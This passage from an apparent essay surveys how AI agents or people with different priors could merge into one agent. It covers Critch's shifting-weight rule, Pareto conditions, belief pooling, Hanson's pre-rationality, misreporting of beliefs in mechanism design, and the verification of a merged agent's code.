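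Either result also changes the weights to 0.9 for the AI that was right and 0.1 for the other. The new weights have no effect on the dollars, because each dollar matters to only one AI. But if the agent then found in the safe an indivisible gold bar that both AIs wanted equally, the bar would go to the AI that had guessed correctly.

Dick and Jane, who disagreed about rain and bicycles, can use the same rule. With equal weights, their merged agent values the red ticket at (0.044 + 0.124) / 2 = 0.084 and the blue ticket at 0.079, so it buys the red ticket, unlike the midpoint agent.

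The midpoint agent always values the bicycle at 0.25, but the shifting-weight agent's valuation depends on the weather. If it rains, Jane's weight rises to 0.75, because she thought rain was three times as likely as Dick did, and the bicycle is worth 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.325. If it stays dry, the bicycle is worth only about 0.231. This dependence violates Savage's requirement of state-independent utility, even though rain doesn't change how much Dick or Jane values the bicycle.

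Giving the merged agent a set of priors instead of a single one doesn't avoid this problem for Dick and Jane. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) studies people and planners who each hold a set of priors and prefer one option to another only if it is better under every prior in the set. If the people's values are diverse enough, a planner who respects their unanimous preferences can give all of them positive weight only if their sets have at least one prior in common. Dick and Jane each have a single prior, and the two priors are different, so they don't meet this condition.

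### Settling bets or discovering values

Critch suggests two ways of understanding the shifting weights. In the first, the merged agent settles bets between the parties. Suppose Alice is 90% sure the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, and Bob is 80% sure they won't. With equal starting weights, Alice's weight rises to 0.82 if they appear, and Bob's rises to 0.89 if they don't. Both welcome this arrangement in advance. If the agent could offer any further bet that both would accept, its policy wouldn't yet be efficient.

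Critch and Russell expect that ordinary contracts between people with different beliefs often settle bets this way without mentioning them. They suggest that stating the bets openly might make contracts more attractive to both sides, as long as the loser is still willing to honour the contract.

The second interpretation treats the hidden coin as a real but unknown fact about which party is right, both about the world and about what is worth pursuing. The agent would then learn about values by observing the world. Philosophers often consider this a mistake, because how things are doesn't determine how they ought to be. Critch agrees that the interpretation is unnatural, but notes that many people feel moral questions have answers that observation can reveal. Someone unknowingly following an efficient compromise between several outlooks might have this feeling whenever the weights on those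 outlooks shifted.

We find the betting interpretation more helpful for a merger. Alice accepts the arrangement because she expects to win, not because she thinks a red cake would show that she deserves it.

### Why the disagreement must be persistent

The proof assumes that the parties know each other's priors and that neither wants to revise its beliefs further. Without this assumption, a party might agree to a bet that it would reject if it knew why the other side had offered it. For example, suppose Alice learns that Bob is confident the cake is green because he has looked in the box. If this lowers her probability of red to 10%, she will expect only 3 from the bet and prefer to split the cake.

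The economist Robert Aumann showed that two Bayesian agents with the same prior can't knowingly continue to disagree, even if they have seen different evidence. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a later result by Scott Aaronson on how quickly such agents can approach agreement. To agree within ε with probability at least 1 − δ, they need to exchange on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, regardless of the number of possible states. If ε and δ are both 0.1, this is on the order of a thousand messages.

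The shifting-weight rule makes a difference only if the parties start with different priors or cannot share their evidence. The AIs at the safe meet this condition. The 2025 paper treats a common prior as a very strong assumption for people and AI systems, so persistent disagreements may well occur in practice.

If Bob has private evidence, Critch suggests that Alice might accept a lower starting weight in return for learning it, which would help her choose a better policy. According to MIRI's *New paper*, which announced Critch's result in 2017, it isn't clear how the parties should carry out such trades in practice.

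### A test on a frozen lake

Desai and colleagues built such a merged agent and ran it in FrozenLake, a simple test environment where an agent moves north, south, east or west across a grid. They added a second goal square so that the two parties would want different things. One party, the optimist, wants the agent to reach goal 1 and is certain that every move works. The other, the pessimist, wants it to reach goal 2 and thinks each move has a 0.2 chance of failing and sliding the agent into a neighbouring square it didn't intend to enter.

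The agent can see where it is, so only the imaginary coin is hidden from it. Desai and colleagues computed its policy by point-based value iteration, a standard planning method that finds good actions for a limited sample of beliefs, in this case 331.

In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent headed towards goal 2, in the top right corner, then turned towards goal 1 at frame 9, after eight moves. This was its only change of direction, although the weights changed a little with every move. The optimist had assigned those eight successes a probability of 1, and the pessimist had assigned them 0.8 to the power of 8, or about 0.17. If the weights had started equal, the optimist's would have reached about 0.86 by then.

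In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. The optimist had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and could never recover. The agent went to goal 2. If the optimist had given failure a 1% chance, this failure would have divided its relative weight by 20, and about 14 successful moves would have restored it.

Desai and colleagues also estimated what the losing party expected at each point, since a party that expects little might want to end the agreement. From each configuration along the two paths, they ran 100 simulations in the world that the loser believed in. In the first run, the pessimist's estimated chance of reaching goal 2 stayed high until frame 9, then dropped sharply. It stayed high because the pessimist expected a move to fail before long, and a single failure would have given the pessimist all the weight. In the second run, the optimist lost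 hope at the first slip.

These runs show that an existing planning method can compute the policy for a small problem, and that a party may go on expecting success until shortly before it loses. They can't show whether the rule is efficient, but the proof already establishes that it is, under its assumptions. The experiment doesn't include an agent with fixed weights, so it doesn't measure how much the parties gain from shifting weights.

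The paper's anonymous reviewers pointed out other limits (NIPS, 2018). The grid has very few states, and neither party's own model contains anything hidden, although the theory was designed for worlds the agent can't fully see. One reviewer said the agent plans with models it has from the start, so the work isn't really reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error. Another doubted that people would insist on an efficient policy, because they often prefer a fair arrangement to an efficient one that favours the other side.

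### What the parties still have to supply

The same reviewer objected that the parties may be unable or unwilling to state their beliefs precisely enough for the rule to work. Critch had listed this as an unsolved problem. He thought the machine would probably have to learn the parties' priors and utility functions, and that the learning method must not reward them for misreporting.

*Contracting with an Agent under Model Mismatch* (2026) addresses unknown beliefs in a related setting. A principal designs contracts to influence an agent that acts on its behalf and has a different model of how the world responds to actions. The principal has to infer the agent's model to offer suitable terms. However, the two remain separate and don't build a joint agent.

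Critch also assumes a clear boundary between the merged agent and its environment. This may not be realistic for software, which other people can copy or simulate. Someone who can simulate the agent might find a threat that works on it and use that threat against both parties. Critch knew of no similar theorem for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

Finally, the parties have to choose starting weights that give each of them at least its fallback. Suppose that without the robot, Alice and Bob would split the cake, for a fallback of 20 each. If Alice's starting weight is below 2/11, she can expect at most 18, so she will refuse. At exactly 2/11, the robot is indifferent between the bet that gives each of them 27 and a policy that gives Alice 18 and Bob 29. Alice would accept the first and reject the second, but the weights don't determine which one the robot chooses.

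Critch suggests changing the utility functions very slightly, so that the outer edge of the attainable pairs becomes curved and each pair of weights selects a single point. The parties would lose a tiny amount of utility. Alternatively, they can write the chosen policy into their agreement, or toss any coin it requires before the robot starts work, as the paperclip and staple AIs did.

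## Keeping the merged agent standard by overriding some agreements

The shifting-weight agent carries out every bet that both parties want, but it has to give up state-independent utility. The parties could instead build an agent with one probability distribution and one ordinary utility function. By the 1989 theorem, this agent will sometimes act against a preference they share, unless it copies one of them. Defenders of this choice argue that some shared preferences should not be followed.

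### Agreeing for opposite reasons

*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) describes a poor country whose people all want a bridge to their fast-growing neighbour. One group expects the bridge to bring in so many goods and people that the country's traditional way of life will disappear, and welcomes this. The other group values the traditions and expects only a little extra traffic, which will make life more convenient and leave the traditions intact. An international organisation will build the bridge if the people agree, so cost isn't an issue. Mongin thinks the organisation should not treat their agreement as a reason to build. He calls it spurious unanimity, because the people share a preference but not the reasons for it.

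Mongin argues that anyone who judges on behalf of a group needs reasons, and that a preference alone isn't a reason. The reasons must therefore come from the members, and here the members' reasons contradict each other. Someone who accepted the first group's forecast and the second group's values would oppose the bridge. Mongin concludes only that the agreement doesn't settle whether the bridge is a good idea.

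We can write the pattern in symbols. Suppose act a leads to outcome c if event E happens and to outcome d if it doesn't, while act b does the reverse. The expected utility of a exceeds that of b by

(2P(E) − 1) · (U(c) − U(d)).

This is positive if both factors are positive or both are negative. So someone who thinks E is likely and prefers c will agree with someone who thinks E is unlikely and prefers d. Dick and Jane's preference for the red ticket has the same structure, since it depended on the product (P − 0.2)(U − 0.25), whose factors were both negative for Dick and both positive for Jane. By Mongin's standard their agreement is spurious, and the midpoint agent does nothing wrong by buying the blue ticket.

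Mongin applies the same argument when nobody is uncertain. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the traditions and also make the poor better off. One group wants the first effect and puts up with the second, and the other group does the opposite. Mongin denies that their shared preference for the bridge is binding. We think this goes too far for a merger. Ada may want a road for her wheat carts and dislike the customers it will bring to Ben's grain store, while Ben wants the customers and dislikes the carts. If both prefer having the road overall, a manager who refused to build it because their reasons conflict would leave them both worse off.

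Most economists who restrict the Pareto principle object only to agreements that rest on conflicting beliefs. Ada and Ben can trade because they like different things without either making a mistake, but if they trade because they expect different things, at least one of them may be mistaken.

### Respecting agreements about known chances

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, illustrate the problem with two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, since the loser dies. Each is at least 85% sure he will win. At 85%, each has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from fighting, so both prefer to fight.

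An agent that averaged the men's beliefs and utilities would call off the duel. It would give each man an even chance of winning, and it would value either man's victory at (1 − 5)/2 = −2. Gilboa and colleagues claim only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify the duel, not that the duel should be stopped.

They propose to respect unanimity only for acts that they call lotteries. An act is a lottery if all the members give the same probability to every event that affects its outcome. If all the members are indifferent between two lotteries, the group must be indifferent too. For a group that maximises expected utility, this restricted Pareto condition holds exactly when

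- the group's probability distribution is a weighted sum of the members' distributions, with weights that add up to 1;
- the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions.

Dai proposed a rule of this form in July 2008 and withdrew it in September. The two sets of weights are separate, so Ada could have most of the influence on the agent's beliefs and Ben most of the influence on its goals. The condition as stated also allows zero or negative weights, and excluding them requires stronger conditions.

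The half about utility is Harsanyi's theorem, since the members agree on the probabilities in a lottery. The half about beliefs is more surprising, because the condition doesn't mention the events they disagree about. We can use a fair coin to see why it follows. Suppose Ada gives rain and frost a probability of 0.3 each, and Ben gives them 0.6 each. Could the merged agent give 0.5 to rain and 0.4 to frost?

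Consider a ticket that wins if the coin lands heads and it rains, or if the coin lands tails and there is no frost. Ada puts its chance of winning at 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.5, and Ben puts it at 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5. So both are indifferent between this ticket and one that wins whenever this one loses. The merged agent must be indifferent too, but it would put the chance at 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55. To be indifferent, it has to give rain and frost the same probability.

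In general, the merged agent's probability for an event can depend only on the probabilities that Ada and Ben give to that event. Because the probabilities of mutually exclusive events add up, the merged probability must be a weighted sum of Ada's and Ben's.

In the safe example, the AIs disagree about whether each guess will work, so the restricted condition doesn't require the merged agent to try either guess. The condition therefore permits the averaged agent that both AIs refused.

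### Ruling out bets

The restricted condition no longer applies once the members disagree about a relevant event, even if the disagreement doesn't matter. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, try to separate disagreements that create a shared preference from those that merely accompany it. They use two examples:

- Ann and Bill have a dollar each. Ann thinks there is a two-thirds chance that oil will cost more than $100 a barrel in a year's time, and Bill thinks there is a one-third chance. They agree that Ann will get both dollars if it does and Bill will get both if it doesn't.
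- Agnes needs $1 million to start a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds. She thinks success is 90% likely but won't risk her own money. Barry, an investor who doesn't mind risk, thinks it is 30% likely and puts up the million in return for half the profit.

Agnes and Barry disagree more than Ann and Bill do, but they don't need to disagree to want the deal. If Barry's share is worth $5 million, any probability above one sixth would justify the investment for both. No single probability would justify the oil bet for both Ann and Bill.

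Under the no-betting condition, a change counts as an improvement only if everyone it affects prefers it by their own beliefs, and they would all still prefer it under some single shared probability distribution. The investment passes and the oil bet fails. Gilboa and colleagues prove that every pure bet fails. Suppose each person starts with an amount of money that is the same whatever happens, and the bet only moves money between them. Under any shared belief, they can't all gain on average, because one person's gain is another's loss. At least one person therefore gives up a certain amount for an uncertain one that is no larger on average, and won't prefer the bet unless they like risk.

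The cake bet fails the test, and so does Dick and Jane's preference for the red ticket. When c is 0.01, Dick would prefer the red ticket only if the chance of rain were below about 0.13, and Jane only if it were above about 0.27.

In the safe example, whether trying both guesses passes the test depends on what we compare it with. Suppose a merged agent plans to keep both dollars, and both AIs ask it to try both guesses instead. The change fails because no single belief makes both guesses worth a dollar, even though neither AI would take anything from the other. But a merged agent that tries both guesses passes when compared with no merger, because each AI gets the same result as it would without merging, plus whatever the merger saves.

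A problem with the condition is that the shared belief can be one that nobody holds. Suppose both duellists admit a one-in-a-million chance that the duel will make heroes of them both, worth 1 to each. A shared belief that this was nearly certain would give both good reason to fight, so the duel now meets the condition. Gilboa and colleagues allow such beliefs because, if each person can be wrong, they can all be wrong together. Their rule also lets an observer check for a shared justification without knowing what anyone believes. They cite a stricter test by Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong that allows only mixtures of the parties' actual beliefs, and the duel would still fail it.

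Unlike restricted Pareto, the no-betting condition doesn't produce a decision rule. It is a test for one proposed change at a time, so parties who adopted it would still have to decide what their agent should do in all other cases.

### Leaving the merged agent's beliefs open

Even an agreed probability can be a poor guide. Mongin gives the example of an urn with many black balls and a few white ones. Suppose 10% are white. Two people each draw a ball, look at it without showing the other, and put it back. An observer then asks them how likely the number of white balls drawn is to be even (zero or two).

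Suppose both people answer 10%. Someone who had drawn a black ball would answer 90%, because the other ball is probably black as well. Both must therefore have drawn white, so the number is certainly even. But an agent that averages their beliefs would answer 10%, as restricted Pareto requires.

*Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty* (Pivato and Tchouante, 2024) avoids this problem by using only agreements that don't depend on what people know. For example, two people may disagree about tomorrow's temperature, but neither has a reason to think its eighth decimal place is more likely to be a 3 than a 7. The mathematician Henri Poincaré used the same idea to explain why people give equal probabilities to the numbers on a roulette wheel without knowing exactly how the wheel moves.

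Pivato and Tchouante divide the possible states ever more finely, so that the members come closer to agreeing on the probabilities of the parts. They apply the Pareto principle only to preferences that persist as the divisions become finer. This makes the group's utility function a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, with no negative weights, but does not constrain the group's beliefs. A separate condition covers acts with only two possible outcomes, which everyone ranks in the same order. If the members maximise expected utility, this condition makes the group's probabilities a weighted average of theirs, without determining the group's values.

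They separate the two conditions because they consider choosing beliefs a question of evidence and choosing utility weights a question of ethics. In a merger the two questions are harder to separate, because each party's share also depends on whose beliefs the agent uses. If the merged agent at the safe adopted the first AI's prior, it would try the first AI's guess and keep the second AI's dollar, whatever positive utility weights it used, so the second AI would object.

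### Pooling beliefs before or after the news

Another drawback of linear pooling appears when new evidence arrives. Suppose Ada is 90% sure that the week will stay dry and Ben is 50% sure. The barometer then falls, which both consider three times as likely before a wet week as before a dry one. Ada's odds on dry weather fall from 9:1 to 3:1, and Ben's fall from 1:1 to 1:3.

| Probability of a dry week | Ada | Ben | Linear pool | Geometric pool |
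|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the barometer falls | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Afterwards, if they update first and then pool | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Afterwards, if they pool first and then update | – | – | 0.4375 | 0.5 |

The linear pool here is the plain average. Under geometric pooling, the merged agent's probability for state s is

P(s) = k · P(Ada)(s)^a · P(Ben)(s)^(1 − a),

where a is Ada's weight, here one half, and k makes the probabilities add up to 1. With two states, equal weights amount to multiplying Ada's odds by Ben's and taking the square root. Odds of 9 to 1 and 1 to 1 give 3 to 1, or 0.75. The evidence divides everybody's odds by three, so it makes no difference whether they pool before or after it arrives.

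A merged agent that pools the parties' beliefs linearly once, when it is created, and then updates by Bayes' rule is consistent. But its beliefs depend on whether the parties signed the agreement before or after reading the barometer, so the timing is one more thing they have to negotiate.

A bigger problem is that a group that pools again after every piece of news can't keep to its plans. Dietrich gives a version of the duel in which both men learn that neither has a superior weapon. The group values the duel at 0.08 and favours fighting if it updates its old average, but values it at −0.19 and calls it off if it averages the men's new beliefs.

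Dietrich asks which rules avoid this. He requires the group to maximise expected utility and to update by Bayes' rule when everyone learns the same thing. Its preferences must also depend continuously on those of its members. When the members agree on all probabilities and are all indifferent between two options, the group must be indifferent too. He proves that, for a fixed set of utility functions, the group must combine utilities linearly and beliefs geometrically.

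Roughly, the argument for the geometric part runs as follows:

1. Suppose everyone learns that the true state is either s or t. All that remains of each member's beliefs is the ratio between the probabilities of s and t, so the group's ratio can depend only on the members' ratios. Updating doesn't change these ratios, so the same was true before the news.
2. Now take a third state, v. The group's ratio of s to v is its ratio of s to t multiplied by its ratio of t to v, and the same goes for each member. The function that turns the members' ratios into the group's must therefore turn products into products.
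3. The only continuous functions that do this raise each member's ratio to a fixed power and multiply the results. The powers must add up to 1, or the group would depart from beliefs that all its members share.

Step 2 needs a third state, and the theorem doesn't hold when there are exactly two. In the barometer example, geometric pooling works because it also handles evidence that leaves every state possible, a property statisticians call external Bayesianity.

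### The price of geometric pooling

Geometric pooling can override beliefs that the parties share. Suppose each AI at the safe assigns a probability of 0.9 to its own guess, 0.01 to the other's, and 0.09 to both being wrong.

| | First guess right | Second guess right | Neither right |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AI | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Second AI | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| Linear pool | 0.455 | 0.455 | 0.09 |
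| Geometric pool | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.32 |

Before rescaling, the geometric pool gives the first two states a weight of √(0.9 × 0.01) each, or about 0.095, and the third state a weight of 0.09. After rescaling, the three states are almost equally likely. The merged agent would therefore pay up to 32% of a working drill's value for a drill that is useful only if both guesses fail, although neither AI would pay more than 9%.

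Dietrich can reply that unanimity can also be indirectly spurious, meaning that people agree on a probability for reasons that contradict each other. Here, each AI trusts its own guess and therefore thinks the drill is probably useless, and they can't both be right to trust their own guesses. An outsider might well take the possibility that both guesses are wrong more seriously than either AI does. But we see no reason for the AIs to want that possibility taken more seriously, since each considers only the other overconfident.

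The result of geometric pooling also depends on how finely we describe the states. If we distinguish only between "one guess is right" and "neither is right", both AIs have the same beliefs, 0.91 and 0.09, and geometric pooling doesn't change them. Linear pooling gives "neither is right" a probability of 0.09 under either description. Dietrich answers that an ideal agent would use one maximally detailed set of states, and that in practice people's probabilities change when they become aware of new distinctions. Even so, the AIs would have to agree on the list of states before they could agree on a pooled prior.

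The geometric pool gives zero probability to anything that either AI gives zero. If each AI gives the other's guess no chance and puts 0.1 on "neither", the pool gives "neither" a probability of 1, which is absurd when each AI is 90% sure of a combination. This veto is useful when the zero comes from evidence. If Ada has looked outside and seen that it is dry, the merged agent should rule out rain even if Ben hasn't looked. But the formula treats a zero from a dogmatic prior the same way as a zero from conclusive evidence.

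Dietrich conjectures that the parties could have both the restricted Pareto condition and pooling that commutes with Bayes' rule only by taking all the merged agent's beliefs from one party.

### Removing the disagreement first

The parties might not need to pool conflicting beliefs if they can find out why they disagree. Often they have seen different evidence, and neither kind of average handles this well. Dietrich (2009), in *Bayesian group belief*, asks what a group should believe if every member gives a hypothesis a probability of 70%. If two people started from the same prior and each reached 70% through independent evidence, the group should believe

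P(H) = k · P1(H) · P2(H) / p(H),

where P1 and P2 are their present probabilities, p is the shared prior, and k again makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the prior was 0.5, the group should put the hypothesis at about 0.84, because two separate pieces of evidence support it. If the prior was 0.9, both pieces of evidence count against the hypothesis, and the answer is about 0.38. Only if the prior was also 0.7 should the group stay at 70%.

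The parties can use this formula without explaining their evidence. They only have to report their beliefs before and after seeing it, which is useful when the evidence is too complex to describe. If their priors differ, they can still work out how far each person's evidence should move the group's beliefs, but they need to settle on a starting prior for the group.

People who can talk to each other may reach agreement without a formula. Aumann's 1976 theorem shows that agents with the same prior cannot disagree once their probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both probabilities, knows that the other knows them, and so on.

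In Mongin's urn example, suppose one person draws a white ball and the other draws a black one. The first says there is a 10% chance of an even number of white balls, and the second says 90%. From these answers, each can infer what the other drew. Both then know that exactly one ball is white, so they lower the probability of an even number to 0. Averaging their first answers would have given 50%. Discussion works better because it lets them recover the evidence behind each other's answers.

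None of this helps the AIs at the safe, whose disagreement comes only from their priors. They would have to ask whether it is reasonable to keep those priors.

### Where priors come from

The economist Robin Hanson thinks it usually isn't. He argues in *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that every prior came from somewhere, and that not every origin gives us reason to trust it. If you learned that someone had put a probe into your brain and changed your prior at random, you would want to change it back.

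To make this precise, Hanson imagines each agent at a stage when it doesn't yet know which priors it and the others will receive. At that stage, the agent has a "pre-prior", a probability distribution over both the state of the world and the assignment of priors. He calls the agent pre-rational if, for every event A,

q(A | p1, p2) = p1(A),

where q is the first agent's pre-prior, p1 is the prior it receives and p2 is the prior the other agent receives. In other words, learning that it will receive p1 must be a good enough reason to believe what p1 implies.

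The right-hand side doesn't contain p2. A pre-rational agent must therefore think that, once it knows its own prior, the other agent's prior contains no further information about the world. If the two priors differ, the agent has to believe that the process that produced its own prior was connected to the truth in a way that the other agent's wasn't.

This is hard to believe of priors that were assigned at random. Hanson gives the example of two siblings, one of whom inherited a gene for optimism. Genes pass to siblings at random, so the optimistic sibling has no reason to think the gene went to the person whose circumstances justified optimism. Hanson concludes that priors should normally be common, and that people whose priors differ must also disagree about where those priors came from.

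If the AIs at the safe accepted this argument, they might reverse their plans. Suppose they learn that each designer picked a combination by rolling dice and then programmed its AI to be 90% confident in it. Both AIs would no longer have a reason to trust their guesses and would want to keep their dollars. The agent with averaged priors would have been right not to try either guess, although both AIs would have refused to build it before they learned about the dice.

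Dai objects to Hanson's condition with an example described in *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a forum essay about their dispute. A programmer tosses a coin to decide whether a robot will believe that coins land heads two thirds or one third of the time. To be pre-rational, the robot would have to treat that toss as good evidence about every other coin. Dai concludes that the condition assumes a rational creator, which a robot may not have had. Hanson replies that he only wants agents to consider what they know about how they came to exist.

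Dai's more practical complaint is that the condition doesn't tell the robot what to believe instead. Dai agrees with Hanson that something is wrong with the robot but can't say how it should repair itself. Hanson answered that a complete method for becoming rational is too much to expect, and that he was adding one constraint to a growing list.

It is also unclear why the argument should apply to beliefs but not to goals. Dai thinks it applies to both, while Hanson thinks it applies only to beliefs. If an agent also had to abandon goals it received by accident, the paperclip AI might have to give up paperclips, and there would be much less to bargain over.

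We find Hanson's argument persuasive when the parties know that chance produced the difference between their priors. It is weaker for two AIs from different designers, since each may have reason to think that its own designers knew more. The AIs would then also disagree about the origins of their priors, which Hanson's condition allows.

### A planner's reasons and the parties' reasons

The people who made a spurious agreement see the case for overriding it differently from an outside observer. Mongin addresses his argument to an observer who judges on behalf of society. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler have in mind, among others, pension funds that trade with other people's savings. Such an observer can reason that two people who bet against each other can't both be right, so their agreement to bet is weak evidence that the bet will do them good. Each bettor can accept this reasoning and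 still want the bet, because each thinks the other is wrong.

Suppose the two gentlemen can merge and will fight the duel if they don't, so each has a fallback of 0.10. The agent with averaged beliefs and utilities would call off the duel and give each of them 0. Both will therefore refuse to merge unless merging benefits each of them by more than 0.10 in some other way. They can refuse because a merger needs both parties' consent, whereas a government can forbid duels without it.

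If the gentlemen discuss their chances and reach the same belief, they will no longer both want to fight. The shifting-weight agent wouldn't make them fight either, since it follows the weighted-sum rule when beliefs are shared. Aumann's and Hanson's arguments are therefore reasons for the parties to revise their beliefs before they merge, not reasons to build an agent that ignores whatever disagreement remains.

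Self-interested parties would have a reason to agree to ban bets if they could do so before forming their opinions. Someone who doesn't yet know what they will believe, and thinks they are as likely to be wrong as the other person, would expect 15 from the cake bet but 20 from splitting the cake. The staple AI had a similar reason to accept equal weights before it knew which goal was easier. But once Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, she has no reason to judge the bet as if she hadn't formed an opinion.

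The parties might also accept a standard agent because it is cheaper to build or easier to check, if each of them values that advantage more than the bets they give up.

Designers of an AI meant to benefit many people, most of whom never sign an agreement, are in the same position as Mongin's observer. They can reasonably refuse to bet one person's future against another's when the only reason to do so is that both expect to win.

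## Making the agreement hold after the merger

Before they see the cake, Alice and Bob both want the robot to bet on its colour. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets 0 and would now prefer an even split, which is worth 20 to him. The bet was good by the beliefs he held when he signed, but he will still get out of it if he can. Alice would do the same if the cake were green.

### When the loser wants to leave

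Bob can't persuade Alice to split a red cake, because she would lose 10. In any merger, a shifting-weight agent's plan remains efficient by the beliefs both parties hold after each observation, as long as both have some weight left, so no change can help one of them without hurting the other. The winner will therefore renegotiate only if the loser can threaten something, such as leaving with his share of the resources.

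Suppose Alice and Bob each own half of the cake and can take their half back after seeing the colour. The loser will always do this, so each can expect only 20 utils from the agreement instead of 27. Before they see the cake, both would like to make leaving the agreement impossible, or at least penalize it. If each gives a trusted third party a deposit worth more than 20 utils, and forfeits it by leaving, the loser will stay.

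Even if each bet is settled at once, a party may still want to leave. In the example with two cakes, suppose the first is red and Alice has already eaten it. The robot will give her the second cake if it is red and split it if it is green. Bob is still 90% sure the second cake is green, so he expects 0.9 × 20 = 18 from staying, less than the 20 he could get by leaving and splitting the cake. If the parties can leave between cakes and then agree on a new bet with equal weights, each expects a total of 54 in advance, compared with 54.9 if neither can leave.

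The loser of a coin toss has the same incentive. In the comments on *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai imagines two countries that both know A would conquer B with probability 0.9, and that a war would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if nothing holds A to the result, it will attack whenever it loses the roll. B's chance of being conquered then rises to 0.99, so B may well prefer to fight at once.

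In the merger Dai had in mind, the original AIs hand over everything or rewrite themselves, so no loser remains to back out. People, companies and countries usually continue to exist after setting up a joint agent. Critch and Russell leave this case to future work. The FrozenLake runs suggest that the temptation to leave can come suddenly.

If the original parties remain, the agent can keep the resources where neither can reach them. If it doesn't, it has to ensure that staying is always at least as good for each party as leaving, which rules out many bets. If Alice and Bob can each always leave with half the cake, this requirement rules out the cake bet completely.

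An agreement that nobody can leave is dangerous if it contains a mistake. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that binding commitments by AI systems can prevent recourse when the stakes are high. Suppose the robot drops every cake it tries to cut. Alice and Bob would both want to change its instructions, so they should build it to accept any change that both of them approve. This wouldn't let Bob out of a lost bet, because Alice would refuse. But a merger that dissolves the original agents removes this safeguard, because it only works while both of them exist to approve changes.

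### When a party lies about its beliefs

The robot also needs to know what Alice and Bob believe, and Bob can gain by lying. The figures below are our own calculation. Suppose the starting weights are equal and Alice truthfully reports that she is 90% sure of red. Bob is 90% sure of green but reports only 54% for green and 46% for red.

If the cake is red, giving it all to Alice scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, and splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.46 × 20 = 27.2, so the robot splits it. (The starting weights are equal, so we can leave them out.) If the cake is green, Bob still gets all of it. By his true beliefs, he now expects 0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 30 = 29, compared with 27 if he had been honest. Alice expects 0.9 × 20 = 18, less than she would get from an even split.

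The lie works because an honest Bob would have a weight of 0.9 when the cake is green, and any weight above two thirds gets him the whole cake. By understating his confidence, he gives up some of this surplus and gains weight when the cake is red, where he needs it. He doesn't have to know Alice's beliefs exactly, since any reported probability of red between 45% and 80% has the same effect.

Alice can do the same. Suppose each of them can either tell the truth or claim to think both colours equally likely:

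| | Alice tells the truth | Alice says 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Bob tells the truth | Alice 27, Bob 27 | Alice 29, Bob 18 |
| Bob says 50% | Alice 18, Bob 29 | Alice 20, Bob 20 |

Each does better by saying 50%, whether or not the other is honest. If both do, the robot always splits the cake, and they lose everything they could have gained from the bet.

Alice could protect herself by looking at the robot's policy before she signs and refusing one that gives her only 18. But lying can still help Bob in the bargaining. If they report their beliefs first and then use Nash's solution, with an even split as the fallback, Bob's original lie gives him about 28.2 by his true beliefs and leaves Alice with about 21.6. If he were honest, they would get 27 each.

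Critch and Russell rule out such lies by assuming that the parties have common knowledge of each other's priors. They call this assumption critical and hope that later work will make it unnecessary.

One alternative is a rule that gives nobody a reason to lie. Bahel and Sprumont (2020), in *Strategyproof Choice of Social Acts*, worked out which rules have this property when people report both their beliefs and their values. They also required the rule to choose the plan that everyone likes best, if there is one. When every plan is feasible, such a rule must give some member their favourite outcome in every state. It builds its plan from three kinds of arrangement, which we can apply to the cake:

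- **Fixed:** Alice gets the cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green, whatever they report.
- **One person chooses:** Alice names the colour she thinks more likely. She gets the cake if she is right, and Bob gets it if she is wrong.
- **Both consent:** By default, Alice gets a green cake and Bob gets a red one. They swap colours if both say they would prefer to.

With Alice's and Bob's actual beliefs, all three give each of them the 27 they wanted from the bet. Under the consent rule, Bob can't gain by lying. If he claims that red is more likely, he keeps the default and expects only 3.

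These rules make honesty safe, but their outcomes can be inefficient or very unequal. They never split the cake, because a split is nobody's favourite outcome. If Alice were only 60% sure of red and Bob only 60% sure of green, they would swap and expect 18 each, although both would prefer a split. If both were 90% sure of red, the default would give Bob an expected 27 and Alice 3.

People may also fail to see that honesty is safe. In *Obviously Strategy-proof Choice of Social Acts*, Panda and Pramanik (2026) consider only rules under which the worst result of telling the truth is at least as good as the best result of lying. They prove that the only such rules are those in which one person decides everything. Their proof depends on people not knowing each other's goals, since someone else's favourite outcome might also be yours. If Alice and Bob already know that each wants the whole cake,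 the consent rule passes this test, because refusing to swap leaves the default in place and agreeing to swap can't lead to anything worse than that.

### Checking what the new agent will do

Even honest parties need to know that the new agent will follow the agreed rule. In his July 2008 proposal, Dai thought checking an AI during its construction would be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

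In a later forum discussion, Dai used an idea from Tim Freeman to explain how two AIs could merge without a trusted third party. Both AIs watch a new machine being built and check that it runs the code they agreed on. They then transfer their resources to it and shut down.

One AI might transfer its resources first, and the other might then keep its own. The machine's code can make this harmless. If only one AI transfers, the machine acts exactly as that AI would have acted alone. It carries out the joint plan only if both have transferred, so neither AI risks anything by going first.

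Freeman originally proposed that an AI prove what code it runs by letting another AI watch its replacement being built. AIs that can read each other's code could then cooperate without merging, by running programs that cooperate only with suitable partners. Participants in the discussion worked out that, in a simple model, merging and this kind of conditional cooperation can enforce the same agreements, those that give each party at least its security level, the most it can guarantee itself whatever the other does.

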